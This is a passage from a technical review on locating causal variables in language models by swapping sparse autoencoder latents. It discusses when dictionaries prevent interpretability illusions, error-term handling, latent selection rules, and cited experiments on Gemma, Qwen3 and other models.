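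Restricting the search to a dictionary stops it from adjusting a direction until the swap works, but it can't separate directions that the dictionary has already combined. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder might compress a discriminative direction and a steering direction into a single latent. A search that selected this latent would report a parasite feature without having adjusted any direction.

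## When limiting the search to a dictionary can prevent these errors

Researchers can list every latent in a dictionary, which is impossible for the infinitely many directions in an activation space. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of ways to find the parts of a model that carry an effect from input to output, describes a two-step procedure that relies on this. Unsupervised training first reduces the directions to a "large—but finite" collection, and causal tests then identify which ones matter for a task.

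The survey recommends dictionaries mainly to researchers who do not yet know how a model does a task. Its example is a model trained on Othello, which recorded "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces" where researchers had expected it to record black and white pieces. For researchers who already have a clear hypothesis, such as a country variable, the survey suggests DAS instead. Using a dictionary to avoid the errors of DAS therefore needs a separate justification, based on what swapping latents can and cannot do.

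### What a swap of latents can change

Write $z_i(b)$ and $z_i(s)$ for the coefficients of latent $i$ on the base and source inputs, and $d_i$ for its decoder direction. Swapping a set $S$ of latents, while keeping everything else at its base value, gives the activation

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{i\in S}\big(z_i(s)-z_i(b)\big)\,d_i$$

Each latent moves the activation along its own decoder direction, by the amount its coefficient differs between the two inputs. DAS also moves the activation along a direction, but it adjusts that direction until the output changes as desired. A search over latents can only choose which of the latents' fixed moves to include.

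Makelov and colleagues point out that swapping along a direction works only if the base and source differ along it and changes along it can affect the output. The false diagonal gets the first property from $x$ and the second from $y$. If no latent combines the two coordinates, a search over latents cannot find such a direction.

In the earlier example, the base activation is (−1, 0), the source activation is (1, 0), and the model gives the source's answer only if $y$ rises to 1. One dictionary has a decoder bias of (−1, 0) and two latents, one writing along $x$ and one along $y$. The $x$ latent has a coefficient of 0 on the base and 2 on the source, and the $y$ latent has 0 on both. A second dictionary, whose latents write along the two diagonals, reconstructs both activations just as well. Each of its latents has a coefficient of 0 on the base and $\sqrt2$ on the source.

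| Latents swapped | Result with latents along $x$ and $y$ | Result with latents along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0), output unchanged | (0, 1), source's answer |
| Second only | (−1, 0), output unchanged | (0, −1), $y$ pushed the other way |
| Both | (1, 0), output unchanged | (1, 0), output unchanged |

The illusion disappears with the first dictionary because no choice of latents changes the output, but it returns with the second, even though the search adjusts no directions. Preventing the illusion therefore depends on how the dictionary divides the space, and fixing the directions beforehand is not enough.

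The same reasoning applies to parasite features, where the steering direction may be active on other inputs. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for the gender of a subject and another for its number. Swapping between "the man" and "the woman" changes the gender latent. Both subjects are singular, so the number latent has the same coefficient for both, and the swap cannot make the verb plural.

### Why training should keep the two directions apart

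A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, and it has no variation to reproduce in $y$ because activations never vary along that direction. A latent that wrote along $y$ whenever it fired would therefore add an error. For example, a single latent along the diagonal could get no closer to the source activation than (0, 1), because reducing the error in $x$ further would increase the error in $y$. The latent would leave half of the squared distance between base and source unexplained.

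The pair of diagonal latents can reconstruct the source input as well as the latent along $x$ can, because the pair's errors in $y$ cancel. But the pair needs two active latents with coefficients that sum to 2.83, while the latent along $x$ needs only a coefficient of 2. Training with a sparsity penalty should therefore favor the latent along $x$.

In the dispute over dormant pathways, Makelov and colleagues conceded that describing the activation by two cancelling diagonals is mathematically as good as describing it by $x$ and $y$. Sparsity gives a reason to prefer one description. If the two diagonals often occurred separately in ordinary text, a dictionary would tend to learn them, and the description with two cancelling signals would become more plausible. If they always occur together, the description with one latent is simpler, but it may not match the model's computation.

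The argument holds for a particular search under three conditions. The variable must lie in a few latents, each latent must write the same thing it reads, and the search must pick whole latents without learning new mixtures of them. Real dictionaries can violate all three conditions.

### Variables that occupy many latents

A latent's coefficient is zero or positive, which suits a property that is either present or absent, but the country variable has many possible values. If a dictionary has one latent for France, another for Japan and so on, the variable consists of all of them, perhaps 200 latents. A swap from Paris to Tokyo must turn the France latent off and the Japan latent on. The search has to find this large set, and it can learn about a country's latent only from examples that include that country. Feature splitting can enlarge the set further.

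Some concepts also do not split neatly into separate directions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* gives the example of the days of the week, which language models can represent as a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that sparse autoencoders fail to recover concepts when their design ignores that concepts differ in dimension or that some cannot be separated linearly. A dictionary's list of candidates therefore depends on the assumptions built into its architecture.

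If a concept occupies several latents, the researcher should swap them as a group. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider representations whose coordinates fall into blocks, with one high-level concept computed from each block. They prove that any invertible change of coordinates inside the blocks preserves every causal explanation built on those blocks, as long as the researcher updates which block values stand for which concept values. Two dictionaries may therefore divide a block differently without changing the effect of swapping the whole block, but this guarantee does not cover swapping just one of several latents.

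The theorem assumes blocks that already match the concepts, so it cannot be used to determine which latents belong together. It also assumes that the change of representation is invertible, but a dictionary loses part of the activation.

### Latents that read one thing and write another

The encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder have separate weights, so a latent can fire in response to one direction and write along another. A single latent could therefore do what a parasite feature does, for example by firing on the subject's gender and writing the number of the verb.

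*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measures the match between the two sets of weights with an alignment score, the inner product of a latent's encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. To see why the score should be 1, suppose a dictionary with one latent and no biases reconstructs an activation perfectly. The activation must then be $\alpha d_i$ for some $\alpha > 0$. The encoder must map it to the coefficient $\alpha$, which requires $e_i\cdot d_i = 1$.

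In every modern dictionary design tested, the scores formed two groups. Many latents were well aligned, but a substantial share had scores near zero. Latents with higher scores were more likely to have a similar latent in a second, separately trained dictionary (a correlation of 0.65) and, more weakly, tended to receive better automated interpretability ratings (0.32).

Brzozowski and Chung propose training that forces the score to equal 1 for every latent. On layers of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this improved reconstruction, almost eliminated dead latents and made dictionaries trained from different random starting points more alike. They also tested how well switching off a few latents removes an unwanted attribute, such as gender, from a profession classifier. The new training did better than ordinary training at every level of sparsity on Pythia, but on Gemma it did slightly worse when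 about 110 or fewer latents were active and better above that.

However, an alignment score of 1 does not guarantee that a latent writes what it reads. The constraint fixes only the part of the encoder direction that lies along the decoder direction, so the encoder direction can also have a perpendicular part of any size. The linear map behind parasite features, for example, reads along $(1,0)$ and writes along $(1,\lambda)$. The inner product of these vectors is 1 for every $\lambda$, so a parasite feature can have a perfect alignment score.

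Reconstruction error penalizes such a latent only if its extra output is wrong on the training text. Suppose that when $x$ is 1 in ordinary text, $y$ is 1 in a fraction $p$ of cases and 0 in the rest. If one latent fires with a coefficient of 1 whenever $x$ is present and no other latent handles $y$, the squared error is lowest when it writes $(1,p)$. With $p = 0.9$, the latent adds 0.9 to $y$ even on task inputs where $y$ should stay at 0. Swapping the latent could then change the model's output through $y$. A separate latent for $y$ would remove the error, but more latents would then be active. Correlations in the training text can therefore put a false connection in the dictionary before anyone searches it.

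Measurements on real latents confirm that what makes a latent fire is often a poor guide to its effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they projected the decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how strongly boosting the latent leads the model to predict one of the 20 after a neutral prompt.

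Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school" instead of "primary", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately produced fluent text about hair.

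Neither latent is necessarily a parasite feature. The first may represent the current word, which the model uses to predict the next one, and the second may fire where a word about hair is likely to follow. A low score on either measure can therefore result from a latent's place in the computation. But if mask selection picks a latent for its effect on the answer, a researcher who reads the texts that activate it may infer a different variable, and so has to check both the effect and the texts.

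### Learning new mixtures of latents

Some searches combine a dictionary with DAS by learning a rotation of the latent coefficients. This removes the protection. In the dictionary with latents along $x$ and $y$, the coefficients are (0, 0) on the base and (2, 0) on the source. Swapping along the diagonal of this coefficient space moves the base coefficients to (1, 1). The decoder turns them into

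$$(-1,0) + 1\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1) = (0,1)$$

and the model gives the source's answer. The illusion is exactly the one that DAS produced without a dictionary. A direction among 16,384 latents also has more adjustable numbers than a direction among the original neurons, so such a search has more freedom than ordinary DAS.

The two-coordinate transformation that Sutter and colleagues added to DAS shows that even a small amount of mixing can cause these errors. A search that is allowed to mix a gender latent with a number latent can join the two, however cleanly the dictionary separated them.

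A mask avoids this problem, even early in training when its weights lie between 0 and 1, because each weight only scales the change in its own latent. If the $y$ latent has the same coefficient on both inputs, its change is zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero.

More generally, Zaghw and colleagues prove that any transformation that mixes separate blocks breaks at least one causal explanation built on them. Their example has two variables, each 0 or 1. The new first coordinate is 1 when the two variables differ and 0 when they agree, and the second coordinate stays as it was. Setting the original first variable to 0 now means copying the second coordinate into the first, so the operation depends on the second coordinate's current value. Some explanations survive mixing, so a search that learns mixtures isn't always wrong, but there is no longer a general guarantee that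 explanations will survive.

### How much smaller the search is

Restricting the search to a dictionary can also reduce the number of candidates, which lowers the chance that one succeeds by luck. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates. A direction in it has 2,303 free parameters, because its length does not matter. A dictionary is a finite list, so we can count the bits needed to name one entry, where each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities.

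| What the search may choose | Size of the search |
|---|---|
| One direction in 2,304 dimensions | 2,303 continuous parameters |
| One latent out of 16,384 | 14 bits |
| Ten latents out of 16,384 | about 118 bits |
| Ten neurons out of 2,304 | about 90 bits |
| Any set of latents out of 16,384 | 16,384 bits |

Parameters can be roughly converted to bits. A list with an entry within 30 degrees of every direction in 2,304 dimensions would need at least $2^{2303}$ entries, so identifying one entry would take at least 2,303 bits.

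Suppose, for illustration, that a useless candidate has an even chance of passing each swap, and that the swaps are independent. Among $N$ useless candidates, the probability that at least one passes all $n$ swaps is at most $N/2^n$. Getting this bound below 1 per cent takes 21 swaps for single latents, 125 for sets of ten, and 16,391 for a mask that may choose any set. Chaudhary and Geiger's country and continent experiments had 3,200 swaps, which were far from independent because they were all built from the same 40 cities. A penalty on the size of the mask therefore matters a great deal. Without it, the search over latents is larger than a search for one direction (16,384 bits against roughly 2,303).

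A smaller search can still produce errors. The calculation accounts only for successes due to chance. A dormant pathway does not succeed by chance, so more swaps of the same kind will not expose it. One latent that joins two unrelated directions is enough to mislead a search, whether it covers 16,384 candidates or two. Researchers also enlarge the search beyond the counted candidates when they try several layers, tokens and dictionaries and report the best result, even if each attempt is small.

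### What a dictionary adds to other fixed bases

As the table shows, searching for ten neurons is a smaller search than searching for ten latents. Neurons are also fixed before anyone labels an example, as are principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Both would avoid the illusion in the two-coordinate example, where swapping neurons changes nothing and the first principal component is $x$. If a small search over a fixed basis were all that mattered, there would be no reason to spend compute on training a dictionary or to accept its reconstruction error.

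A dictionary has to offer a better chance that the true variable is among the candidates. A single neuron often isn't the true variable, because models spread a concept over many neurons. Principal components can combine neurons, but they never outnumber the coordinates, and they depend only on variances and correlations.

Suppose a model represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, and only one is active at a time. The activations are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They vary equally in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot single out one pair of axes. A dictionary with three latents can assign one to each concept and reconstruct every activation with a single active latent. To replace the second concept with the first, we swap the values of their two latents and get exactly (1, 0). If we instead changed only the first neuron to its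 value for the first concept, we would get (1, 0.87), which represents none of the three.

This advantage depends on whether the superposition hypothesis is roughly right for the variable being studied. If a model stores the variable in a few neurons, a dictionary has no such advantage and adds its own errors. Whether latents do better in practice is an empirical question.

### Features of the data and features of the model

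Some interpretability researchers object that a dictionary trained on one layer's activations describes patterns in those activations, which may not be the units the model computes with. The activations may encode structure in the text that the model doesn't use. A sparse autoencoder can't distinguish this structure from what the model does use, because its training doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations.

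A layer that computes the square of a number illustrates the problem. Ten hidden units respond to different ranges of the number, and the next layer computes a weighted sum of their values that approximates the square. Later layers use only this sum. A dictionary trained on the ten hidden values could learn interpretable latents for different ranges of the number without learning the sum, because the information that identifies the sum is in the output weights.

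Sparsity can also lead the dictionary to divide concepts differently from the model. Suppose a model handles colour and shape separately, and its inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. If the dictionary had separate latents for blue, red, square and circle, two would be active for each object. Only one would be active if each of the four latents stood for a combination, such as blue square, so training may well produce those instead.

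A search for the colour variable then fails. With a blue square as the base and a red circle as the source, the swap should produce a red square. The blue-square latent is on only for the base, the red-circle latent is on only for the source, and the red-square latent is off for both. Every mask therefore produces a blue square, a red circle, both objects, or neither, and none produces a red square. The model does have and use a colour variable, which DAS could find.

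*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem. If automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish dictionaries for trained models from dictionaries for models with random weights, then easily described latents are poor evidence of what the model learned. Some of their apparent meaning may come from the text alone.

One reply is that the second step of the procedure is causal. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* describes unsupervised methods as largely correlative and relies on later interventions to select the relevant units. If the model ignores the structure that a latent describes, swapping the latent should not change the answer, and mask selection should leave it out. This answers much of the worry about false positives, provided that swapping a latent changes only the feature that the latent detects. Interventions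 still can't find the colour variable, because the dictionary has no unit for it.

Others reply that a dictionary can be useful even if its features don't match the model's own units. For example, it is informative to know that a layer distinguishes red squares from blue circles, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. This argument is reasonable for exploring a model, but less so for causal variable localization, where the goal is to determine whether the model has a particular variable that can change independently of the others.

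A third response is to use more information about the computation when training the dictionary. Researchers have trained dictionaries to preserve the model's final output, or to predict a component's output from its input. These methods can discourage latents that have no effect. They do not remove the preference for whole objects over separate colours and shapes, because training for sparsity still favours it. Structure the model doesn't use can also persist from one layer to the next.

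### Whether an explanation should limit its maps

In the twentieth century, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, the claim that a physical system carries out a computation becomes trivial. The proof that an unlimited alignment map can match almost any network to any algorithm is a modern, stronger version of this argument.

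*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) responds by separating implementation from explanation. Its example is a circuit that receives two pairs of inputs and reports whether the pairs have the same relation, equal or unequal. The obvious algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. A second circuit computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also records whether the first pair is equal, but nothing later uses this record.

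The second circuit never separately computes whether the second pair is equal. A map can still recover that variable, because the second pair is equal exactly when the record and the final answer agree. One can also intervene consistently on the recovered variables, although some interventions require replacing the function that computes the answer. Geiger and his co-authors accept that the second circuit implements the obvious algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives complete control over it, but they do not think the algorithm is a good explanation of how the circuit works.

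In their view, a good explanation also predicts what happens beyond the cases already studied. If a child who has learned to compare relations between shapes and faces really uses the general algorithm, the child should also manage with arrows. A map is more likely to support such predictions when it refers to states native to how the system works. An artificial construction that fits only the original examples gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

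This is a reason to prefer a dictionary to directions fitted to a few dozen cities. Its latents come from a wide range of text, so they at least describe patterns that recur outside the task. But Geiger and colleagues do not single out dictionaries, and they expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the purpose of the explanation. They warn that mask selection, like DAS, may locate a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. They also cite experiments in which located variables helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as a price comparison in a different currency. Those experiments used linear maps, so a search doesn't need a dictionary to find variables that generalize.

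## Running the search over dictionary latents

Before selecting any latents, a researcher must choose the hypothesis, input pairs, layer, token and dictionary. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) applies the whole procedure to two 36-layer Qwen3 models to look for a variable that records what kind of thing a subject is, for example that Amsterdam is a city.

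### From a hypothesis to a dictionary

The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for the subject's class and others for its remaining attributes. Suppose the base is Amsterdam and the source is Australia. After a successful swap, the model should complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands. The two subjects must belong to different classes, because otherwise a swap that did nothing would also give the expected class.

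Zhang and colleagues used 1,099 individual subjects from 54 classes. In a parallel search, they used 1,113 subjects that are themselves classes and looked for the broader class each belongs to. They kept only prompts that the unmodified model answered correctly and accepted any of several correct answers.

They swapped activations in the residual stream at the subject's token, testing every layer. With every method, swaps in the earliest layers seldom changed the class, and the effect grew towards the middle of the model. In late layers the other attributes often stayed intact, apparently because the swap had little effect on anything. A researcher who chose the layer by how well it preserved other attributes could therefore pick one where the swap does almost nothing. For dictionary latents, the best average of the two scores came at layer 13 for individual subjects and layer 12 for classes.

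A dictionary describes only the site whose activations it learned to reconstruct, so the available dictionaries often limit the choice of layer. Having more latents, or more active at once, usually improves the reconstruction, but a wider dictionary also enlarges the search and may split the variable across more latents. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, choose width and sparsity by weighing the reconstruction error, the share of latents inactive on an average input, the share that never fire, and the overlap between decoder directions.

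None of these measures shows whether the dictionary has latents for the variable in question, which is a reason to repeat the analysis with a second dictionary. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, require the second dictionary to come from the same site as the first, with a different width and a similar number of active latents. It may leave at most half of the activations' variance unexplained, and at most twice as much as the first dictionary. They excluded the candidate for GPT-2 because it left 73 per cent unexplained, compared with 14 per cent for the first dictionary.

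### Keeping or discarding the error term

The researcher runs the model on the base and source inputs, saves both activations at the chosen site, and encodes them. Let $z'$ be the base coefficients $z(b)$ after the selected latents have taken their source values. There are two common ways to turn $z'$ into an activation from which the model can continue. One, which the previous section used, adds only the change in the swapped latents to the original base activation:

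$$h'_{\text{keep}} = h_b + W_{\text{dec}}\big(z'-z(b)\big)$$

The other decodes all the coefficients and puts the result in place of the activation:

$$h'_{\text{replace}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The two results differ by exactly the base's error term, $h_b-\hat{h}_b$. The first keeps it, and the second discards it.

For example, suppose an activation has three coordinates. The model answers "France" if the first is larger than the second and "Japan" if it is smaller. A positive third coordinate means Europe, a negative one means Asia, and zero gives no answer about the continent. The dictionary has a France latent that writes along the first coordinate and a Japan latent that writes along the second. It has no latent that writes along the third, and its decoder bias is zero.

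The activation for Paris is (3.0, 0, 1.0), and the encoder gives the France latent a coefficient of 2.8. The reconstruction is therefore (2.8, 0, 0), which leaves an error term of (0.2, 0, 1.0). For Tokyo, the Japan latent has a coefficient of 2.4 and the France latent is off.

| | Error term kept | Error term discarded |
|---|---|---|
| No latents swapped | (3.0, 0, 1.0): France, Europe | (2.8, 0, 0): France, no continent |
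| Both latents swapped | (0.2, 2.4, 1.0): Japan, Europe | (0, 2.4, 0): Japan, no continent |

Both swaps change the country. When the researcher discards the error term, the model also loses the continent. The top row shows the same loss when nothing is swapped, so the swapped latents don't cause it. Without that row, the search would seem to have found latents that mix the two attributes.

Discarding the error term can also make a search look too successful. Suppose the France latent had a coefficient of only 0.5, with most of the information about France in the error term. Keeping the error term would give (2.5, 2.4, 1.0) after the swap, and the model would still answer "France". Discarding it would give (0, 2.4, 0), and the model would answer "Japan". The selected latents carried only a sixth of the evidence for France, and the swap would succeed because discarding the error term removed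 the rest.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies an image model, adds only the change in the selected latent to the original activation, because decoding all the latents would mix the intended effect with reconstruction errors. If the latent keeps its original value, this method leaves the activation unchanged. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) also adds only the change when it transfers a group of latents from one sentence to another. Guo and colleagues also keep the reconstruction error term in every intervention.

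Zhang and colleagues replace the activation with the decoded coefficients. On new individual subjects, their latents produced the source's class in 47 per cent of the swaps and preserved the other attributes in 35 per cent. The reconstruction may explain some of the lost attributes, because the model had answered these prompts correctly only with its original activations.

Researchers who replace the activation can measure this damage separately. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also runs the model with an activation that has been encoded and decoded but not edited, and compares each intervention with that run. In the example above, this baseline would reveal that the reconstruction had deleted the continent, but not the problem with the weak France latent, because the unedited reconstruction, (0.5, 0, 0), still gives "France".

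Keeping the error term is therefore the safer default for causal variable localization. A swap can then fail because the base's error term still carries the old value, but such a failure means that the selected latents do not carry enough of the variable to change the answer.

### Four ways to select latents

To compare selection rules, we need an output score that can change gradually, such as the logit of "Japan" minus the logit of "France", because the model's answer alone can hide partial effects. In the example, swapping only the France latent gives (0.2, 0, 1.0), and swapping only the Japan latent gives (3.0, 2.4, 1.0). The model answers "France" both times, although each swap moves it most of the way to answering "Japan".

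| Selection rule | Computation for one pair | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation or probe weight | Encoding only | Whether the latent affects the output |
| Gradient attribution | One forward and one backward pass | Effects that change with the size of the edit |
| Exact patching | One run for each latent that differs | Latents that matter only in combination |
| Learned mask | One forward and backward pass per training step | Other sets of latents that would work equally well |

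Selecting latents by correlation or probe weight requires only the coefficients and the labels. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, fitted a sparse linear classifier to predict the subject's class from the latents, then swapped the latents the classifier used. This takes little compute, but it selects latents before anyone has tested what they do.

Gradient attribution estimates the effect of a swap from the slope of the output score. If $F$ is the score, the estimated effect of swapping latent $i$ is

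$$\Delta F_i \approx \big(z_i(s)-z_i(b)\big)\; d_i\cdot\nabla F(h_b)$$

The first factor is the change in the latent's coefficient, and the second is how fast the score rises as the activation moves along the latent's decoder direction. A single backward pass gives $\nabla F(h_b)$, which is enough to compute the estimates for all the latents. If the score in the example is the second coordinate minus the first, its gradient is (−1, 1, 0). The estimate is then 2.8 for the France latent and 2.4 for the Japan latent, and together they take the score from −3.0 to 2.2. These estimates are exact because the score is linear. Researchers also use this method to trace sparse feature circuits, which are networks of latents that together produce a behaviour.

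Both the gradient and the change in a latent's coefficient matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks latents by the average size of the gradient alone, which finds latents to which the output is sensitive. This ranking could place a dormant latent high, even though its coefficient is zero on both inputs and swapping it therefore has no effect. The paper then checks its ranking by direct intervention, which would expose such a latent.

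Exact patching swaps one latent at a time and runs the rest of the model. Even with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this takes relatively few runs because most latents are off for any given token. In the Gemma 2 2B dictionary that Guo and colleagues used, about 41 latents are active on average. At one token, then, typically no more than about 82 can differ between the base and the source, and swapping the others has no effect. A thousand pairs need at most about 82,000 runs instead of 16 million. The main weakness is that some latents change the output only when they are swapped together. If two latents each suffice to keep the answer at "France", swapping either one alone may do little, and exact patching will underestimate the effect of both.

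A learned mask evaluates latents together. The method grew out of work on neurons. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) looked for the smallest set of neurons that would change a prediction, such as the form of a verb. Like later masks, it used a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no choice to include each neuron, but it also learned the values to put in the selected neurons. In a mask for interchange interventions, those values come from the source input, so the search has fewer ways to create an artificial effect.

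A mask will preserve other attributes only if its training rewards this. Zhang and colleagues trained neuron masks and DAS subspaces, once on the class question alone and once with questions whose answers should not change. Adding those questions raised the share of preserved attributes by 8 percentage points on average and lowered the share of changed classes by 5 points. Likewise, if a mask over latents is trained only on questions about the country, it may select latents for everything that distinguishes Paris from Tokyo.

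### Predicting what a latent does

Guo and colleagues compared correlational and gradient-based predictions. They tested one dictionary in each of four models, using eleven tasks that included factual recall, antonyms, arithmetic and indirect object identification. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 for measurement. The output score was the log-probability of the correct answer, standardized within each task.

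To select latents, they used FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for correlations between latents. They then ablated each selected latent by setting its coefficient to zero at every token except the first. They predicted the result from the gradient on the same prompt and, separately, from a linear probe that related the answer's log-probability to the activation along the latent's decoder direction at the final token.

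| Model | Site of the dictionary | Latents | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with actual effect, gradient | Correlation with actual effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Input of block 6 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 12 | 16,384 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 22 | 131,072 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 16 | 32,768 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

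The gradient almost always showed whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability. Its estimates of the size of the change were less reliable in the two Gemma models. The figures cover only ablations that had some effect, and the Llama figures come from just 23 combinations of latent and task.

The probe scored worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe used only the final token, and many latents never fire there, so it predicted no change for them even when they mattered at earlier tokens. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens removed almost all of these zero predictions, but in three of the four models the sign of the probe's prediction still disagreed with the gradient estimate in 34 to 54 per cent of cases. Some of that disagreement is noise, because each group of comparable prompts was small, but the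 averaged probes were clearly not a substitute for the gradient.

The gradient has limits too, because it describes only the slope at the starting point. Guo and colleagues tested this by pushing activations along the latents' directions. For small pushes, the gradient's estimate matched the actual effect almost perfectly. When the push was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the correct sign in at least 93 per cent of cases in every model. At five times that size, it was off by more than half in 39 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on how they selected the latents. Swapping one latent between natural inputs stays within the range where the gradient works well, but swapping dozens together may not.

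#### The languages of Turkey

On one prompt, FDFI's ranking of latents did not match the sizes of their effects. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time (a probability of 0.349). FDFI had selected 39 latents for tasks of this type. Ablating the latent it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted effects of 0.012 and 0.224 in standardized units, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

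The example is an illustration rather than evidence of how often this happens. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that considered only cases where gradient-based selection had done better. The same latent had smaller effects on similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy.

Selecting latents for a large effect is also different from looking for a variable. On this prompt, removing the latent ranked 23rd made the model more confident in the correct answer, "Turkish", so the latent is a poor candidate for the place where the model stores Turkey's language, despite its effect on the output.

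#### Choosing sets of latents

In a broader comparison, Guo and colleagues used each rule to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated them on prompts that the gradient rule had not seen. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe weight. They also beat sets chosen by the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring prompts in 24 combinations, and FDFI's sets in 23. The confidence interval for the advantage over FDFI included zero, so that advantage could be due to the particular tasks.

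This comparison favours the gradient rule, which selects for the same kind of effect that the test measures. The comparison does not show that the selected latents carry a particular variable, since the test did not include questions about whether other attributes stayed the same. In a search for a variable, gradient attribution is best used to shorten the list of candidates. Exact swaps can then confirm them, and a mask trained on both kinds of question can select which ones to combine.

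Researchers have found similar results when building a single direction for a chosen concept instead of selecting latents. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared six such methods on 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions built from activations were best at detecting the concept, and those built from gradients were best at changing the model's output.

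### Why natural inputs are not enough

Guo and colleagues also proved that data from natural prompts generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention. In the earlier example, the dormant coordinate $y$ is 0 on every natural input, so a model that ignores $y$ and a model whose answer depends strongly on it can behave identically on all of those inputs. Every correlation, probe weight and difference between groups is then the same for both models, but raising $y$ to 1 has no effect on the first and a large effect on the second.

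The proof generalizes this construction. It starts with the model's actual response to its activations and adds a linear function that is zero on every natural activation but has a slope in some direction along which natural activations never vary. This changes nothing observable, but if the average edit moves even slightly in that direction, a suitable slope can give the intervention any effect, positive or negative. A researcher could rule this out only by knowing in advance that the model's response cannot have such a slope.

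In the experiments, more than 99.9 per cent of a typical push lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This was mainly because each group contained at most eleven prompts, whose differences can span no more than ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. A large body of text covers many more directions, including those of latents that fire on it, so the theorem doesn't establish how badly correlations would do with much more data.

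A researcher who has the model can compute the gradient, which gives the slope even in directions along which natural inputs never vary. The gradient can therefore make a pathway look important even if natural inputs never activate it. Swapping whole latents limits this risk because the change in each coefficient comes from two real inputs.

### Testing the selection on new inputs

The last step is to measure interchange accuracy on pairs that were not used to choose the layer, the dictionary or the latents. Zhang and colleagues tested new subjects with the prompt templates from training, and subjects from training with new templates. For individual subjects, the latents changed the class in 47 per cent of swaps with new subjects and 40 per cent with new templates. For classes, the figures were 58 and 62 per cent. Neither test combined new subjects with new templates, which would be the hardest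 case and the closest to ordinary use.

They also reported the layer and settings with the best average score on new subjects. That score is probably somewhat too high because they used it to make the choice. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set would avoid this, but trying 36 layers would still require a correction for multiple comparisons.

An average can also hide large differences between the values of a variable. Zhang and colleagues broke down the results of a DAS search by class and found that airports, countries, currencies and universities did well, while food, materials and bodies of water did badly. Some classes did better on one side of the swap, such as national parks as the base and proteins as the source. Breaking down a country search in the same way could show that the selected latents work for France and Japan but not for countries that were rare in the training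 pairs.

### Adding labels to the dictionary

If no latent matches the variable, a researcher can use labels to change the dictionary itself. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, first train a sparse autoencoder without labels and then continue training with a list of named concepts. They assign one latent to each concept and leave thousands of others free to reconstruct everything else. In their experiments the concepts are relations, such as a person's birth city, employer or university. The second stage minimizes

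$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_c),\,r\big) + \lambda_2\,\big\|\mathrm{corr}(z_c,z_f)\big\|^2 + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(V(z_c)),\,y\big)$$

Here $z_c$ holds the coefficients of the named latents and $z_f$ those of the free ones. The first term is the usual loss for reconstruction and sparsity. The second makes the latent for the question's relation $r$ the most active named latent. The third discourages correlations between named and free latents, to keep the concept from spreading into the free ones. The last term requires a small added network $V$ to predict the answer $y$ from the named latents alone.

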